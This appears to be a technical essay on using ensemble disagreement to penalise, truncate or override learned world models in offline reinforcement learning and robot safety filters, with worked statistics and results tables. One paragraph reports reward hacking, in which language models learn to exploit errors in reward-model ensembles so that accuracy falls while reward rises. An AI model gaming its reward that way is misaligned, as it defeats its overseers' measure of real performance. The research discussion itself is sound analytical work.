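An alarm only has to detect errors in the steps it is given, but training searches for whatever the model rates most highly. Suppose a model rates 10,000 plans of equal true value, with errors drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The highest-rated plan is then the most overrated one, by about 3.85 standard deviations on average.

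Now subtract βu from each rating, where u is an uncertainty score with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ with the error. The variance of the remaining error is

1 − 2βρ + β²,

which is smallest when β = ρ, leaving 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.55, the remaining standard deviation is √(1 − 0.55²) ≈ 0.84. If the errors and scores are jointly normal, the model still overrates the winning plan by 0.84 × 3.85 ≈ 3.2. A plan that was truly better by 3 standard deviations, with an accurate rating and average uncertainty, would usually lose to it.

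Rating only 1,000 plans without a penalty would have lowered the overestimate by about the same amount. For a penalty to halve the overestimate, the correlation would have to be about 0.87.

This is an idealised calculation, not a forecast for MOPO. Lu and colleagues found the 0.55 correlation between ensemble standard deviation and squared error on Hopper's imagined rollouts. Squared error is unsigned, but a policy exploits only errors that make a plan look better than it is. If the model overrated and underrated plans equally often at every level of uncertainty, u would have no correlation with the signed error, and the penalty would have no value under the formula.

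The penalty could still help in that case, because the uncertain plans would have the largest errors in both directions. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the plans and 1.32 for the other half, which gives the same overall variance as before. Without a penalty, the model overestimates the winning plan by about 4.9. A penalty large enough to exclude the uncertain half lowers the overestimate to about 1.8, though it also excludes any good plans in that half. The benefit therefore depends on how uncertainty relates to the largest overestimates, which a single correlation does not measure.

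Language models have a similar problem. Developers often train them against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. This is called reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and it describes several real hacks they failed to prevent. An ensemble can save computation by attaching several output heads to one shared network, much as RWM-U does. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that also varied weights inside the network resisted hacking better than ensembles that varied only the linear heads. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluator models judged a language model's solutions during training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first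 and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same collapse had occurred with a single evaluator. The language model had apparently learned to produce answers that the evaluators overrated together.

### Ending rollouts at a frozen threshold

Zymla and colleagues use a disagreement threshold to end forecasts during model training. They set it after a warm-up period, based on the disagreement at the second forecast step, and then keep it fixed. For ANYmal D, they took the median over the last ten warm-up rounds and averaged it across at least three training runs, which gave a threshold of 0.081.

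The next table compares the adaptive schedule with fixed forecast lengths. Errors are in normalised units. The step counts for the eight-step and adaptive schedules are the training steps each needed to match the accuracy of the 32-step schedule. The other two counts cover the full training run.

| Training schedule | Forecast steps used in training | Final error over 32 steps | Final error over 160 steps |
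|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 3,250 | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Always 8 steps | 1,090 | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| RWM-U, reimplemented | 4,800 | 0.321 | 0.419 |
| Ended by disagreement | 924 | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The adaptive schedule needed 72% fewer forecast steps than the 32-step schedule and gave the lowest error over long forecasts. The reduction in computation is useful, but it is not evidence of safer behaviour. When Zymla and colleagues trained policies in the resulting models with a disagreement penalty, they found no clear difference between the adaptive and fixed schedules. They describe the threshold as a way to shape training, not to certify rollouts in deployment.

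A frozen threshold allows the same amount of ensemble disagreement throughout training, but predictions with the same disagreement need not have the same error. If the ensemble members gradually come to agree on a mistake, the threshold will not exclude it. The threshold also has to be set again for each task. The same procedure gave 0.133 for Ant.

A trained model may not transfer either, even between datasets from the same type of robot. Zymla and colleagues ran the released RWM-U model on their own ANYmal D data, and it did no better than always predicting the average state. They did not report how much its five heads disagreed, which would have directly tested whether disagreement warns of such a failure.

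For policy training, Ni and colleagues base the threshold for truncating rollouts on the ensemble's disagreement on the dataset, so the threshold would double if retraining doubled every score. By default they use the highest disagreement value, which can depend on a single unusual transition. A lower percentile is less sensitive to outliers, but it ruined NEUBAY's policies. False alarms can therefore do serious harm in policy training, even though they only cut short simulated rollouts and don't stop a physical machine.

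### A filter that overrides the policy

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* introduces UNISafe, which uses disagreement to decide when a backup policy should take control of a robot. It trains a latent world model on a fixed dataset that includes some labelled failures. A classifier learns to recognise those failures, and an ensemble measures uncertainty about each transition. UNISafe then combines the two in a safety margin:

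ℓ = the smaller of the classifier's margin and κ(ε − u),

where u is the uncertainty, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive scale factor. The margin is negative if the state resembles a known failure or if u exceeds ε.

UNISafe intervenes before the margin turns negative. Inside the world model, it learns a value V, roughly the lowest margin the robot would later reach if it acted as safely as possible. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and checks its V. If V is too low, the backup policy chooses the action instead. A robot arm that is about to tip a stack of blocks can therefore pull back while it can still avoid tipping them.

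Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row covers 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
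| Known failures and largest predicted variance (MOPO's score) | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Known failures and estimated data density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Known failures and Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The Jensen–Rényi divergence measures how much more uncertain the members' combined prediction is than their separate predictions are on average. It is meant to separate disagreement among the members from the randomness they predict. Using this measure, the filter cut failures from 30% to 20% and raised the success rate. Using the variance of the means instead led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. A filter could prevent every failure by never letting the arm move, so the failure rate has to be read alongside the success rate.

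The filter overrode 38% of actions, far more than a human supervisor could review. This rate is workable because the backup policy keeps the arm under control, and the arm can often still finish the task. The same alarms would be much more disruptive if each one halted the machine or required human help.

In a simpler experiment, the filter's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. A simulated car had to stay out of a region that never appeared in its training data. With the chosen threshold, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the figure for unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 cut the figure for safe states only to 85%. At least in this experiment, setting the threshold too high was far more dangerous than setting it too low by the same amount.

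The car experiment also showed why a filter should score the transition and not just the predicted state. When the model simulated driving into the unfamiliar region, it predicted that the car would end up in a familiar, safe place, much like the drift in Dreamer's long rollouts. A density estimate based only on the predicted state recognised 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% when it also used the action.

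On a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. UNISafe led to fewer failures than the filter that ignored uncertainty. Because every sequence had ended in failure, the replay tested for missed errors rather than false alarms.

They assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbance. They say that reliable deployment would also require a monitor to detect when the whole system's confidence drops. The monitor could request help from a person, but their main experiments do not test how often a person would have to respond or whether they would respond in time.

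### What a conformal threshold guarantees

UNISafe sets ε by conformal prediction, using trajectories held out from the training data. The procedure can be illustrated with 99 such trajectories.

1. For each trajectory, find the uncertainty level that no more than 5% of its steps exceed.
2. Sort the 99 levels from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 90th as the threshold.

With at least 90% probability, no more than 5% of the steps in a new trajectory from the same source will then exceed the threshold. This holds even if the uncertainty score is unrelated to error.

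The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar behaviour but not missed errors, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar behaviour. An alarm that never went off would also satisfy it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy acknowledge that the model can still mispredict a familiar transition.

They also argue that a transition above the threshold can reliably be classed as unfamiliar, because familiar transitions seldom exceed it. This does not follow when unfamiliar transitions are rare, because most transitions above the threshold can still be familiar.

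### When the policy changes its own data

The conformal guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the new trajectory must be statistically indistinguishable from the calibration trajectories when they are shuffled together. Offline training usually breaks this condition because it aims to produce a policy that behaves differently from the one that collected the data.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car passing a pedestrian who moves away as it approaches. The car predicts the pedestrian's path without allowing for this reaction and keeps a safety radius around the prediction. The radius should contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. When the researchers calibrated the radius only once and then changed the car's policy, it contained the whole path in almost no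 runs. Their corrected method needed a radius of about 0.78, compared with about 0.54 for the outdated one.

The correction adds a margin for the change in policy. If q is the radius calibrated under the current policy, the next policy uses

next radius = q + β × the size of the policy change,

where β limits how much the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's actions. The size of the policy change depends in turn on the next radius, so the researchers also assume a limit on how strongly the planner responds to the radius. The product of the two limits is κ (unrelated to the κ in UNISafe's margin). When the radius is shrinking, the equation becomes

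next radius = (q + κ × current radius) / (1 + κ).

In the second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius started at 8 metres, and the first calibration gave q ≈ 1.31. With κ = 0.6, the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.8 metres, so the radius moved only part of the way towards q. After five updates the radius was about 1 metre, and coverage had stayed above 90%.

Coverage did not fall sharply in the quadcopter simulation, even without the correction. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, so they behaved much the same whichever policy the first one used. A threshold can therefore remain valid after the policy changes, but the original guarantee no longer ensures that it will.

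The correction requires new runs after each update, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collected 1,000 each time in the car simulation and 200 in the quadcopter one. It also requires a safe starting radius and a limit on how strongly the environment reacts. An offline user cannot collect new runs, and the dataset may contain little information about how the environment reacts to new behaviour. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly concludes, for another family of controllers, that a calibrated threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data and that the next policy needs an added offset.

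*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method better suited to recorded data. It starts from a safe policy, meaning one whose risk the user already accepts, and calibrates how far a new policy may depart from it. The effects of the new policy are not known in advance, but its action probabilities are known exactly, so the method limits the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an action is under the new policy than under the safe one. An action that the safe policy takes 10% of the time and the new policy takes 20% of the time has a ratio of 2.

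Because the calibration sets the limit, the guarantee applies to the policy finally chosen, not just to each candidate separately. This addresses the selection effect that makes the best of 10,000 plans look too good. The method still needs the situations the policy meets to stay similar, and any finite limit on the ratio excludes actions the safe policy never takes. So it could support a moderate change in Hopper's stride, but not the untested kick.

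### Limits that do not depend on the ensemble

An imperfect uncertainty signal can still be useful. UNISafe's filter allowed a third fewer failures than a version that checked only for known failures. In the penalty experiments on unfamiliar tasks, even a crude score turned a useless policy into a useful one. Vakalis found that disagreement barely ranked errors under random actions, but still recommends it as the default signal for ranking errors, treating it as informative only near the training data.

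Using ensemble disagreement to stop a robot is much easier to justify when a second safeguard limits the damage from the errors it misses. Suppose the stop misses 10% of dangerous steps, and a separate limit on the robot's speed fails to prevent harm in 20% of dangerous steps. If the two fail independently, 2% of dangerous steps cause harm. If the speed limit tends to fail on the same steps that the stop misses, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the speed limit would add no protection beyond the stop.

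Safeguards that share an ensemble are likely to fail together. If all its members wrongly predict that Hopper will land its kick, the penalty is small, the rollout continues, the robot does not stop and nobody receives a request for help. Training with a penalty can make this worse by steering the policy towards errors with low uncertainty scores, which a stop based on the same scores is least able to detect. The AUC of 0.93 may therefore overstate how well such a stop would work. A second ensemble trained separately could catch some of these errors, but not those caused by gaps in the dataset that both ensembles share.

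Some independent limits can be built into the dynamics model. Ni and colleagues use layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed overall size. With k features and output weights W, the predicted state can move by at most √k × ‖W‖ in one step, and by at most H times that in H steps. In their HalfCheetah test, predictions stayed bounded with this limit but started to diverge rapidly after about ten steps without it. The limit still applies when all 100 models agree on a wrong prediction, although it does not make that prediction correct.

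Other limits should apply to the machine itself. Caps on torque and speed, a physical barrier, or a simple backup controller that engineers have tested separately can all work whether or not the learned model is right. However, a speed cap tight enough to make every missed error harmless may prevent the robot from doing its job. A useful uncertainty score lets a designer loosen such limits for familiar behaviour, but the limits for unfamiliar behaviour should be safe even when the score is low.
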